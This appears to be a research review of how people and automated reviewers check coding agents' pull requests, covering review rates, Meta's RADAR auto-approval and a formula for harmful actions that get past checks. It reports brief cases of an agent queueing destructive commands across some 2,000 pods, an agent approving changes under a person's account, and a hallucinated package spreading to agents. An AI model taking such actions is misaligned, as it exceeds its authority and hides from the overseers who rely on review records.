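The remaining repositories lower the overall figure. In those repositories, people commented on 2,454 of 23,980 agent pull requests, or 10.2%. AIDev has no human pull requests from them, so it can't show whether people there comment more often on each other's code than on agents' code.

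For this comparison, Duma and colleagues pooled the shared repositories, so a few with many agent pull requests could dominate the agents' figure. They did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes. They removed 1,044 supposedly human pull requests that agents or other bots had written, but some of the rest probably contain AI-written code too. They counted an approval without a comment as no review, so all the shares of recorded human review are too low.

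### What people wrote

People took part in reviewing human and agent pull requests about equally often, but when they commented on an agent's, an AI reviewer usually did too. In the shared repositories, 16.5% of human pull requests and 5.7% of agents' had comments only from people. Among pull requests that had any review, the shares were 25.2% and 8.1%.

Duma and colleagues found that 25.9% of people's comments on agent pull requests were commands to an agent, such as asking Copilot to fix a failing test, compared with 1.6% on human pull requests. They sorted the comments using text patterns, and the results matched their own reading in 96.5% of 800 cases.

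A reviewer may give an agent a command after reading its code carefully. For example, a reviewer who tells the agent to handle an empty list on a particular line has found a fault and chosen the quickest way to get it fixed. But a person can write "fix the tests" without reading the code, and a pull request with only that comment still counts towards the 30%.

People participated in agent and human pull requests at equal rates, but they wrote less about the agents' code. They left 4,164 comments on the 9,616 agent pull requests, or 43 per 100, and 4,128 on the 5,574 human ones, or 74 per 100. These counts exclude commands to agents and other automated tools but include remarks such as "thanks" and "LGTM" ("looks good to me").

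Projects still merged 71.5% of the same 33,596 pull requests, or about 24,000, according to *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026). Even if these included all 5,350 that a person had commented on, about 18,700 were merged without a comment from any person. That is at least about 78% of the merged pull requests, although people may have approved some of them without commenting.

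### A newer sample

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) examined 230 agent pull requests merged between 7 May and 5 June 2026. They came from public repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least 10 stars. For 55.7% of the pull requests, GitHub listed a reviewer who was neither a bot nor the author.

| Agent | Merged pull requests with a human reviewer | Median time to merge |
|---|---|---|
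| Cursor | 87.5% | 4.3 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | 78.3% | 43 minutes |
| Devin | 41.7% | 17 minutes |
| Codex | 38.7% | 11 minutes |
| Jules | 37.5% | 1.2 hours |
| Claude Code | 33.3% | 25 minutes |

The human review rates of 16% in 2025 and 56% in 2026 aren't comparable enough to show a rise. Amplifying sampled only merged pull requests, presumably counted people who approved without commenting as reviewers, and had a different mix of agents and projects.

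The sample is also small, at 230 pull requests. The 95% Wilson interval for the overall figure is 49% to 62%, and the figures for individual agents are much less certain because each of the six agents has an average of only 38 pull requests.

The mix of agents affects the overall figure even more. Claude Code had the lowest share of human review, and in October it opened about three quarters of the public pull requests that Amplifying counted for these six agents. Weighting each agent's share by those October counts lowers the overall figure from 56% to about 38%. The estimate is rough because the October counts include smaller repositories and pull requests that nobody merged, but it probably represents public agent pull requests better than 56% does.

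Copilot's share may be so much higher than Claude Code's and Codex's partly because of the accounts they use. Copilot opens pull requests from its own bot account, so the developer who asked for the work can count as the reviewer. Claude Code and Codex open them under the developer's account (Farrag, 2026, *Reviewing Beyond the Change*), so that developer is the author and doesn't count as a reviewer. This doesn't explain the low figures for Devin and Jules, which also use bot accounts.

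### Inside one company

Public data can't show how companies review agents' work in private repositories. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of one company, Bashi AI, a London startup whose software analyses confidential financial documents for lenders. Manji is its technical lead. Between 21 July and 16 October 2026, the company's three-person engineering team merged 786 pull requests, and at least 84% of them involved agents.

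Until late September, administrators could merge without anyone else's approval. A second account approved 127 of the 391 pull requests from that period (32%) before they were merged, not counting routine updates by a bot. From 3 October, GitHub enforced a rule that every change to the main version needed this approval, and the share rose to 100% (263 of 263).

But for 71 of the 263 (27%), the only valid approval came from a coding agent using Manji's account. GitHub recorded each as an ordinary approval by Manji. The agent reviewed the code before submitting the approval. Manji made some of the decisions personally and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which. In at least 57 of the 71, an agent had also worked on the change.

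The other 192 merges (73%) had an approval from one of the two engineers' accounts. Even these don't show that an engineer read all the code. When Manji asked the engineers to rate from 1 to 5 whether they read and understood every changed line, one answered 3 and the other 4. The first uses AI agents to read the changes, run the tests and draft the review, then checks their findings and decides whether to approve. That engineer reads "a good part of the diff, but not every line". (A diff is the list of changed lines.)

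These percentages come from one small company and were reported by one of the people involved, so they may not hold elsewhere. The case still shows that requiring approval can raise recorded review to 100% without ensuring that anyone reads every change. A company that wants to know how much code its people read would have to ask them, because its GitHub records could look the same whether or not they read it.

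### What the records miss

GitHub's records can be identical whether or not a developer read an agent's code before merging it. One developer might ask Codex for a new feature, read every line on their own screen and merge it, while another merges a similar change without opening it. Each developer counts as their pull request's author, and GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own work. A developer who has read the code also has little reason to write comments to themselves.

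Some oversight happens before there is a pull request to review. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers start supervising an agent when they configure it and plan the task, and keep checking as it works. A developer who stops an agent halfway and corrects its approach may prevent a serious fault, but the pull request shows only the corrected code.

The records can also overstate review. Chung and Hassan point out that a 30-second approval looks the same in them as a thorough one. The share of pull requests that somebody read carefully could therefore be higher or lower than the recorded share.

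The account that merged a pull request is also weak evidence of whether a person reviewed it. Chung and Hassan found that an automated account made only 54 of the merges in their data (0.24%), and a person had already reviewed 33 of those changes. A human account nearly always makes the merge, but its owner may not have read the code. At Bashi AI, agents also issued nearly all the merges made through Manji's account, so a merge from a person's account may have been made by an agent.

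These problems affect a well-known finding about oversight by a single developer. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida and Hou, 2026), a paper for a workshop at the data science conference KDD 2026, examined 25,264 of AIDev's agent pull requests from May to July 2025. In 78.9% of cases, one person both reviewed the change and committed code to it. In another 9.8%, one person reviewed it and only the agent wrote code, so a single person handled the pull request in 88.7% of cases.

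This seems to contradict the 61% with no recorded review in nearly the same data. The main reason is that Raida and Hou counted people who merged or closed a pull request as participants, along with those who reviewed or commented on it. They also had no category for pull requests without a reviewer. Many of their "reviewers" may have done nothing visible except press the merge button.

The 78.9% may also overstate how often people edited the agent's code. Raida and Hou recognised agents' commits by names such as "codex" in the author, committer or message fields. If Codex made a commit under its user's name and no field contained such a name, they counted the commit as the user's work. This was probably common, because Chung and Hassan found that a human account had made the first commit in at least 95.6% of Codex's pull requests. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of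 AI coding agents* (2026) describes a developer who reads the agent's code, fixes it and merges it. In many cases, the records would look the same if the developer had only started Codex and accepted the result.

The more reliable finding is that only 11.3% of the pull requests involved two or more people. Projects with up to five contributors averaged far more agent pull requests than larger ones, because a few of these small projects were extremely active. Some small projects may have had nobody available to give a second opinion, which would help explain the low rate of comments outside Duma and colleagues' shared repositories. But most agent pull requests in large projects also involved only one person.

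Raida told Help Net Security that projects had merged 81.2% of the pull requests handled by one person and 80.3% of those handled by several. The two groups aren't directly comparable, because the most common type of change was a new feature in the single-person group and a fix in the other. A second reviewer may also have improved the code before the merge, so the similar merge rates don't show that a second reviewer is useless.

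### What reviewers look for

Developers who do review agents' code say they are stricter with it than with people's code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 software practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about pull requests written by people and those written mainly by AI. Nearly 65% said they initially trusted the AI-written ones less, and 61% said they needed more evidence before approving them.

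| Answer | Human pull requests | AI-written pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approves mainly after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Blocks approval if part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Asks for clarification about complex code | 70.9% | 50.0% |
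| Stops reviewing if it's unclear who is responsible for the code | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Respondents were also more likely to run or inspect tests on AI-written code (65.0%, compared with 52.1% for human code). Reviewers can run a test without trusting it, because the agent may have written the test and repeated a wrong assumption from the code. Reviewers who don't trust the tests have to work out for themselves what the code does in the important cases.

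Their technical standards changed much less. Missing or weak tests would make 47.7% of them stop reviewing a human-written pull request and 46.9% stop reviewing an AI-written one. Many also wanted somebody who could answer for the AI-written code. A third chose a statement such as "I can explain and maintain this change" as one of the most useful things to receive with an AI-written pull request, about twice as many as for a human-written one.

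These are statements about what reviewers would do, and the records give reasons to doubt them. In Duma and colleagues' data, reviewers wrote fewer comments on agents' pull requests, whereas people who demand more evidence might be expected to write more. The two findings can both be true, because many agent pull requests never reach a second reviewer, while Rahman and colleagues recruited some of their respondents from people who had already left review comments in AIDev. The respondents may also be less strict than they think. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers judged small code revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label had no clear effect on which revisions they accepted, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

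Reviewers also draw on their knowledge of the rest of the project. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 158 people said AI-written pull requests were harder to approve. The most common reason, given by 40.5% of them, was that the code might not fit the project's existing design or unwritten rules. For example, an agent may write a new function because it hasn't found an existing one that does the same thing.

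Farrag looked for comments in which reviewers pointed to such existing code. In 2,034 repositories, 6.5% of 92,042 review comments on agent pull requests named a file, function or other item outside the proposed change. For example, one reviewer told an agent to use a helper function from another file. The true share is probably higher, because Farrag's software missed about four in ten of these references in a validation sample.

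Comments that named something outside the change were more common in larger repositories. With ten times as many code files, the odds of such a comment were 1.35 times as high, which would raise a 6.5% share to about 8.6%. The simplest explanation is that a larger project has more existing code to refer to. Agents' limited view of a large project could also contribute, but reviews of human pull requests in the same repositories showed a similar increase. Farrag found no consistent evidence that repository size matters more for agents.

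Another finding seems to suggest that agents' code gets closer attention. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, studied 278,790 review conversations attached to particular lines of code in 300 projects. Conversations started by a person had 11.8% more rounds when the code was written by AI than when it was written by a human. The difference is small, because conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, and 11.8% more is about 1.97, or one extra comment in every five conversations.

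The count also includes the agent's own replies. In one conversation of 16 turns, an agent offered to open a separate pull request and then said it couldn't, and the reviewer complained that it should have said so before offering. A longer conversation therefore doesn't show that the reviewer examined the code more closely, because they may have had trouble getting the agent to do something. Zhong and colleagues classified code as AI-written only if an agent's own account had opened the pull request, which leaves out most work by Claude Code and Codex.

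Questions meant to understand the code, such as why the author had removed something, made up 31% of people's opening comments on human-written code but only 17% on AI-written code. Respondents to Rahman and colleagues' survey were also less likely to ask for clarification about AI-written code. Reviewers may ask fewer questions because they doubt that the agent, or the person who prompted it, can explain why the code was written that way.

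## What happens when agents act faster than people can review?

A better check lets through a smaller share of harmful actions, but the number it lets through still grows as agents take more actions. Code review is limited mainly by reviewers' time. As software teams used more AI, their pull requests waited much longer for a first review, and the teams merged more of them without review. Some open-source maintainers now limit how many pull requests outsiders can open.

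### How many harmful actions get through

If agents take *N* actions, a share *p* of them is harmful, and a check catches a share *c* of the harmful ones, then

harmful actions that get through = *N* × *p* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions and one in 10,000 is harmful, which makes 100 harmful actions.

| Check on every action | Catch rate | Harmful actions that get through |
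|---|---|---|
| People, at the rate of Anthropic's paid testers | 13.6% | About 86 |
| Auto mode, on the same commands the testers saw | 89% | 11 |
| Auto mode at launch, on real overeager actions | 83% | 17 |

The catch rates are measurements, although the 83% comes from only 52 actions. The total of a million actions and the harmful share of one in 10,000 are assumptions. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many actions in ordinary coding work are harmful. If the share were one in 1,000, every number in the last column would be ten times as high.

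At its measured false alarm rate of 0.4%, auto mode would also block about 4,000 harmless actions out of the million, or nearly 50 for every harmful action it stopped. After a block, the agent usually finds another way by itself. If a person had to check each blocked action instead, at 33 seconds each as in Hossain's experiment, it would take about 37 hours. Checking all million actions at that speed would take more than 9,000 hours, or over four years of full-time work.

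The catch rate can also fall as the number of actions grows. As Anthropic's testers saw more prompts, their catch rate fell from about 17% to 5%. In this example, that drop would raise the number of commands getting through from 83 to 95. The increase is small because the testers missed most of the commands even at the start.

Growth in the number of agent actions can cancel out the benefit of a better check. Raising the catch rate from 13.6% to 89% cuts misses to about an eighth, so a company whose agents then took eight times as many actions would miss about as many harmful ones as before. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. If their agents' actions grew by the same amount, 100 harmful actions would become 125, and the better check would miss about 14 instead of 11. That is still far fewer than the 86 that the weaker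 check would have missed out of the original 100.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts actions, but one action can do thousands of times as much damage as another. During a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (small units that each run part of a program). It also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. Auto mode blocked the commands, but if it had missed them, the formula would have counted only a handful of failures.

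The formula also gives only an average, which hides the effect of repeated mistakes. Suppose all 100 harmful actions are the same mistake, made by 100 copies of one model. A classifier would probably judge them all alike. In the extreme case, the average number let through is still 11, but the classifier has an 89% chance of stopping all 100 actions and an 11% chance of stopping none.

Copies of one model can get stuck on the same problem. In an experiment at Anthropic, 16 copies of Claude worked together on a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form a computer can run. When they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. InfoQ (2026) reports that Nicholas Carlini, who ran the experiment, solved this by having each agent compile a random part of the kernel with an established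 compiler, so that they hit different bugs. The collisions wasted work but did no wider harm. There seems to be no well-documented case of many copies of a model independently causing the same damage in live systems.

A single mistake has spread widely through copying. A language model invented a software package called react-codeshift, apparently by combining the names of two real ones. According to Aikido, a security company, the name first appeared in a set of 47 AI-written "skills", which are instruction files for agents. Other developers copied the files, and somebody translated them into Japanese. By January 2026, 237 repositories contained instructions for agents to install the nonexistent package.

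*Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes how Eriksen registered the name that month with an empty package, which agents then began to download. An attacker who had registered it first could have run code on those agents' computers. Agents downloaded the package only a couple of times a day, so the immediate damage might have been small. But the mistake had reached hundreds of projects before anyone checked whether the package was real.

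Agents' changes can also be acceptable individually but conflict when combined. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, found that 79.4% of agent pull requests in the AIDev collection were open at the same time as another one in the same repository. They tried to combine one pair of pull requests from each of 716 repositories. The changes conflicted in 19.8% of pairs by the same type of agent and 41.7% of pairs by different types, such as Codex and Cursor. Only 0.5% of all overlapping pairs were by different types. In about a quarter of the conflicting files, one agent had deleted a file that the other had edited.

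These conflicts delay work but are fairly safe, because Git, the program that combines the changes, reports them and stops. But Git can't detect every kind of conflict. Suppose one agent changes a function so that it needs an extra input, while another adds code that calls it the old way. Each pull request passes its tests, and a reviewer could reasonably approve both, but the program no longer builds once both are merged. Running CI again on the combined code would catch this error, but not every contradiction between two changes. Xu and colleagues describe such hidden conflicts but did not test for them, and there seems to be no well-documented case of agents breaking a live system this way.

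### How much time code review takes

If a team receives 40 agent pull requests a day and each takes 20 minutes to review, reviewing them all takes more than 13 hours. Both numbers are assumptions. A developer who can spend four hours a day on reviews would get through 12 of the 40, so the team would need more than three such developers to keep up. With only one, it could let the backlog grow by 28 pull requests a day, cut each review to six minutes, or merge most of the code unread.

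Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) suggests that teams do several of these at once. Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering work, analysed two years of data from 22,000 developers on more than 4,000 teams. It compared the two quarters when each team used AI least with the two when it used AI most.

| Measure | Change from lowest to highest AI use |
|---|---|
| Median wait for a first review | +156.6% |
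| Median time in review | +441.5% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% |
| Pull requests merged with no review by a person or an AI | +31.3% |

A first review that used to arrive after four hours would now arrive after about ten. The rise in unreviewed merges is also relative, so a team that used to merge 10 in every 100 pull requests without review would now merge about 13 that way.

These figures mostly describe developers who use AI to write more code, because unsupervised agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests in the data on their own initiative. AI use also grew over time, so other changes during those two years, such as layoffs, could explain part of the increase. Faros published only the measures that had a statistically significant link with AI use, which leaves out any that stayed flat. The exact percentages may not apply elsewhere, but waits should get longer when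 pull requests become larger and more numerous and the number of reviewers stays the same.

### Who bears the load

Reviewers say that much of the work has shifted to them from the people who submit code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports further results from what appears to be the same survey as *Plausible Is Not Enough*. Since AI-written pull requests became common in their projects, 77.8% of respondents had seen more pull requests to review, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. One respondent objected to a change that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

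The researchers call this extra work "reviewability debt". A pull request may look finished although nobody has explained its purpose, tested the risky parts or agreed to maintain it, and the reviewer then has to fill the gaps. Passing CI often isn't enough. 52.3% of respondents said they would probably accept a person's refactor (a change that reorganises code without altering what it does) without further explanation if it passed CI, but only 19.7% said the same of an AI's. The question about AI always came second and mentioned human explanation, so the true effect of AI authorship may be smaller than this gap suggests.

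Newcomers are worse off too. Of the 195 respondents who gave a substantive answer about communication, 27.7% described becoming more direct or teaching less when reviewing AI-written code. Maintainers have traditionally corrected beginners' mistakes hoping that some of them will stay and share the work. They have less reason to do this if they suspect that the contributor will paste the comments into an agent.

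The increase in pull requests across open source was modest in 2025. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) used activity from 2023 and 2024 to predict how many pull requests 294 popular repositories would have received in 2025 without a surge in AI-assisted contributions. The repositories received 6.8% more than predicted, or about 520 more a week in total, an average of fewer than two per repository.

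About 497 of those 520 came from people who contributed more than once, not from the flood of strangers the title suggests. People who contributed only once added about 25 a week across all 294 repositories. But their success rate fell much more. Projects merged about 41% of their pull requests, compared with a predicted 50% or so. Their code may have been worse, or maintainers may have become quicker to reject strangers. The study has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that changed in 2025.

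The load has grown since then and is very uneven. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests that maintainers had marked with words such as "slop", a common insult for low-quality AI output. It found 1,786, with the monthly count rising from 62 opened in January 2026 to 335 in July. Only 76 repositories had any, and 42% were in just two, the AI library transformers and the Python tool click. The true number is certainly higher, because many maintainers close such pull requests without labelling them. Different labelling habits could also explain part of the concentration.

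Automated reviewers may attract more submissions, which can leave maintainers with more work even if review gets faster. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer in 2025. Submissions and maintainers' workload rose sharply at first. People's contributions later declined, but the increase in pull requests from bots lasted. Review became more efficient for people's pull requests, while bots' pull requests took longer to review and merge.

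### Limits on volume

Since June, GitHub (2026) has let maintainers cap how many pull requests a user without write access can have open. A user who reaches the limit has to close a pull request or get one merged before opening another. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. In August, GitHub let organisations set the limit for all their repositories at once (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

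The developers of GRASS, a free mapping program, discussed the cap on their mailing list that month. Karlovská (2026), in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, suggested that allowing each person only two or three open pull requests might also improve the quality of those requests. Choinière (2026) reported in a reply having left the list of exempt users empty, so that the cap would still apply if somebody hijacked a close collaborator's account.

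A cap of two or three would limit the most prolific accounts but probably wouldn't stop most unwanted pull requests. The 1,786 unwanted pull requests in Raskin and colleagues' data came from 1,074 accounts, and the median account had opened one. Because the cap applies only to pull requests that are open at the same time, an account with a cap of two could still submit about 20 a month if maintainers closed each one after three days. Inside a company, the cap would not restrict agents that work through employees' accounts with write access.

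Some projects refuse unsolicited work. Since February, GitHub (2026) has let maintainers turn off pull requests or accept them only from approved collaborators. In the survey by Afroz and colleagues, 71% of 229 open-source practitioners said they were likely to close submissions without review if they saw obvious warning signs, such as a drastic rewrite nobody had approved. In January 2026, the project behind cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws after AI-generated reports had reduced the share of valid ones from about one in six to one in 20 or 30.

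Closing submissions unread saves the most time but can turn away useful contributors. Raskin and colleagues found that maintainers usually gave no reason for flagging or closing a pull request as slop, and some relied on little more than a feeling that it looked AI-written. When a newcomer's pull request looked like careless AI work, 55.6% of the reviewers surveyed by Rahman and colleagues would ask the contributor to show that they understood the change before reviewing it, and only 12.6% would close apparently unedited AI output. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* describes a planned compromise that would let contributors bypass a pull request limit automatically if, for example, the project had already merged their work.

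Teams can also require smaller changes. Faros recommends limiting agents to pull requests small enough to deploy on their own. Smaller changes are easier to read and less likely to conflict with the main version. *AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) tested 107,026 unmerged agent pull requests for conflicts. About 10% of those with around two changed lines had a conflict, compared with nearly 30% of those with around 25.

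But splitting a change doesn't necessarily reduce the number of conflicts. If a 25-line change became 12 small ones, each with an independent 10% chance of a conflict, the chance of at least one would be about 72%, although each conflict would probably be easier to fix. Splitting also creates more pull requests to review. A team that turns its 40 daily pull requests into 80 smaller ones saves reviewing time only if the average review takes less than half as long.

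## Can automated review replace a human reviewer?

Automated review has already replaced human reviewers for some routine, low-risk changes. Meta's system has merged more than 331,000 changes, and the changes it reviewed caused far fewer incidents than other changes. But Meta gave the system its safest changes, so the results don't show that automated review catches faults as well as people do. Studies of other AI reviewers mostly describe the reviewers' comments and don't measure how many faults they miss.

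### How Meta's RADAR decides

Meta (2022) required a review of every change to its code, "without exception". Reviewers have since fallen behind. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that the number of changes per developer rose 51% in a year, mostly because of agents, and that the average change roughly doubled in size. Colleagues reviewed a shrinking share of changes within 24 hours. Meta therefore built RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review; "diff" is Meta's word for a proposed change), which works like this:

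1. RADAR identifies the source of the change. If it came from a script that edits code by fixed rules, and engineers have approved that script, RADAR can accept the change without any AI review. Other changes go through the steps below.
2. It checks whether the source is eligible. Many changes come from RACER, Meta's agent for routine work, which follows "runbooks", stored prompts for one kind of task, such as removing unused code. A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no production incidents (failures in live systems) in the past 60 days and people rarely reverted or rejected them. Each runbook also has a daily limit. An employee's change qualifies only if the author has a suitable role and takes turns responding to failures.
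3. Fixed rules exclude open-source code, code covered by American financial-reporting law, and anything that needs an additional review.
4. A machine-learning model, the Diff Risk Score, estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. By default, an employee's change must be among the safest 5%. An agent's must usually be among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if its runbook has a strong record.
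5. A language model reads the code and sorts each edit into safe categories, such as new log messages, or risky ones, such as a possible security flaw. It must find every edit safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.
6. The change must pass fixed validation checks, including CI.
7. If an agent wrote the change, RADAR merges it after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. If an employee wrote it, the author can merge it at once and a colleague reads it afterwards. Nobody has to read it if it also meets a stricter set of criteria.

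A change that fails any of these checks goes to a human reviewer. Organisations within Meta can set their own risk thresholds, and one organisation effectively skips the risk score for agents' changes and relies on the AI reviewer.

Adams and colleagues don't report how often changes rated 8 out of 10 or higher turn out to be faulty, so nobody outside Meta can tell whether that threshold is strict.

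### Why the low incident rate doesn't show that RADAR is safer

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them when Adams and colleagues wrote their paper. Teams reverted the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and the incident rate was one fiftieth as high. The way Meta selected the changes can explain these differences, which are too large to be due to chance across so many changes.

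The risk score alone could produce a large gap. Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging the riskiest 10% of changes and thereby catching 60% of those that cause incidents. Compared with the average incident rate, the two groups would then have

riskiest 10%: 60 / 10 = 6 times the average

other 90%: 40 / 90 = 0.44 times the average

The rates differ by a factor of 13.5 before any change in how the code is reviewed. RADAR usually selects more strictly than this, since it also requires a clean record and an AI reviewer must judge every edit to be of a safe kind. Selection alone could therefore produce a fiftyfold difference. That difference could even hide some harm from automated review, if human reviewers would have let through fewer incidents on the same easy changes.

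Adams and colleagues don't adjust any of their comparisons for risk, and they acknowledge that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random. Their rates also cover all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it didn't merge. Some of those may have gone to a human reviewer, and others may never have been merged, in which case they couldn't have caused an incident.

One footnote addresses the question more directly. Experts at Meta examined the incidents by hand and seem to have judged that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them, though the wording is not entirely clear. This is useful evidence, but the experts worked for the company and knew how each case had ended.

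The effect of relaxing the risk threshold is also unclear. Meta raised it from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, after which RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues conclude that this increased approvals without making the system less safe. But they don't give the earlier approval rate, and their incident figure covers the whole period, so it could hide a rise in incidents after the change.

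RADAR almost certainly saves time, but how much is uncertain. Adams and colleagues report that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", which is impossible, since a time can't fall by more than 100%. They may mean that changes reviewed by people took more than three or four times as long to close. They also report that the median time spent in review fell by 35%, which is possible.

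### Meta's experiment with the riskiest changes

Meta could find out what human review adds by sending a random half of RADAR's eligible changes to people. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, describes a randomised experiment Meta has run at the other end of the risk scale. For five weeks, Meta randomly split the riskiest 5% of changes, as ranked by the same Diff Risk Score, into two groups. The 7,981 changes in the control group went through normal review. Meta assigned the other 7,813 an extra reviewer who knew the code or the author's work well, and authors saw a warning if they tried to merge without resolving the risk. They could still merge if they gave a reason.

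| Outcome | Change compared with normal review |
|---|---|
| Changes the author abandoned | +13.1% |
| Changes whose final version was no longer high-risk | +9.6% |
| Long comments by reviewers | +9.0% |
| All comments by reviewers | +6.2% |
| Time from first publishing to merging | +0.45% |

These are relative increases. If 20% of changes in the control group ended up below the high-risk threshold, for example, the share in the other group would be about 22%.

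Because Meta assigned the changes at random, the extra reviewer and the warning very probably caused these differences. However, the experiment can't separate their effects. An author who saw the warning may have rewritten the change before the extra reviewer read it.

It also didn't measure incidents. The main evidence that risk fell is a lower score from the same model that flagged the change, and whoever wrote the change had a reason to lower that score. Some of the rewritten code was presumably safer, but some may have scored lower without being safer.

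A second experiment, on 5,372 changes, tested a better way of choosing the extra reviewer. The chosen reviewers commented 9.9% more and accepted 7.8% more changes, but the share of changes that ended up below the risk threshold didn't measurably differ.

Both groups in the first experiment had normal human review, so the result is about the value of additional scrutiny. It supports having people spend more time on risky changes, but it can't show what happens when Meta removes the only human reviewer from a safe change.

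### GreenLight and other automatic approvals

In November 2026 PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for building AI models, adopted a version of RADAR called GreenLight. GreenLight lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from the project's maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

PyTorch (2026) had announced the plan in May and said it intended only to speed up pull requests that were already easy to review, not to lower its standards. The plan limited automatic approval to maintainers who could already approve changes to the files in question, so a stranger's pull request would still need a human reviewer.

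The limit makes sense for code that a maintainer has written or read. But an agent such as Claude Code often works through its user's account, so a maintainer could submit agent-written code without reading it. If GreenLight then approved the pull request, no person would have read the code, although the system relies on trust in the author.

InfoQ reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Sonar, a company that makes code-checking software, describe similar ways to automate approvals while keeping human reviewers on risky changes. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests on GitHub, in November. Since September, GitHub's own Copilot has been able to give approvals that count.

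Some software companies have gone further than PyTorch. The web hosting company Vercel used to require human approval for every pull request in its largest repository, which receives more than 400 a week. According to Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, an agent now reviews and merges more than half of them, and the average time to merge has fallen from 29 hours to 10.9. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* puts the share at just over 19% for its two main codebases, although agents do most of the work on more than 93% of the pull requests there.

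At Customer.io, which makes marketing software, AI approval cut the time to merge from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes. Bates's *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* reports no production incidents from the first 500 pull requests approved this way. By the formula used earlier for zero successes in 720 attacks, zero incidents in 500 pull requests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8%, or one in every 130. Many teams would consider that rate too high for changes they had selected as safe.

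### How accurate AI reviewers are

A long run of successful approvals is weak evidence that a reviewer can find faults, because most changes have none that anyone later fixes. In the comparison by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, 3.68% of agents' merged changes later needed a verified fix. A reviewer that approved all of those merged changes without reading them would have been right about 96% of the time. To judge an AI reviewer, a team needs to know what share of faulty changes it misses and what share of good changes it wrongly flags.

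Two large studies from 2026 examined AI reviewers, but neither measured these rates. *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) covers 7,416 comments that bots left on 4,532 agent pull requests. The researchers had GPT-5.1 rate each comment from 1 to 10, after checking a sample of its ratings against their own. The comments averaged 8.7 for conciseness but 6.9 for relevance to the code. Only 14% were about fixing bugs, while more than half were in a mixed category, mainly remarks about configuration.

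The more comments bots left on a pull request, the less relevant those comments were on average. The correlation was weak, at −0.2, and large or complicated changes may attract both more comments and less relevant ones. But a developer sorting through many irrelevant comments may overlook the one that matters. Relevance is also a lower standard than correctness, since a bot can make a relevant comment about a line that has nothing wrong with it.

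In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) found an AI review on 248,641 of 2.83 million agent pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, or 8.8%. Their data cover only AI reviews, so people may also have reviewed some of these pull requests. In the more popular repositories that Duma and colleagues studied, AI reviewers commented on about 35% of agent pull requests.

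Lin and colleagues found that developers accept only a minority of the suggestions made by CodeRabbit, a popular AI reviewer. The acceptance rate is an imperfect measure of how many suggestions are correct, because a developer may reject a correct suggestion because it is trivial, or accept a bad one without thinking about it.

A single accuracy figure could mislead even if it were measured well. In *AI 可以核准 PR 了，先別急著把它算進 Required Approval*, a Chinese-language post advising teams not to count AI approvals toward the required total too soon, ryanvale (2026) points out that ten correct verdicts on documentation can't make up for one wrong verdict on a change to access rights. A team needs to know which kinds of change its AI reviewer handles badly.

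### Whether similar models miss the same faults

An agent usually tests its own work before submitting it, so any fault that remains is one the agent has already overlooked. If the reviewer runs on the same model, it may overlook the fault for the same reason. Suppose the author's own checks and the AI reviewer each miss a share *m* of faults, and *r* is the correlation between their misses. The share of faults that get past both is

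*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

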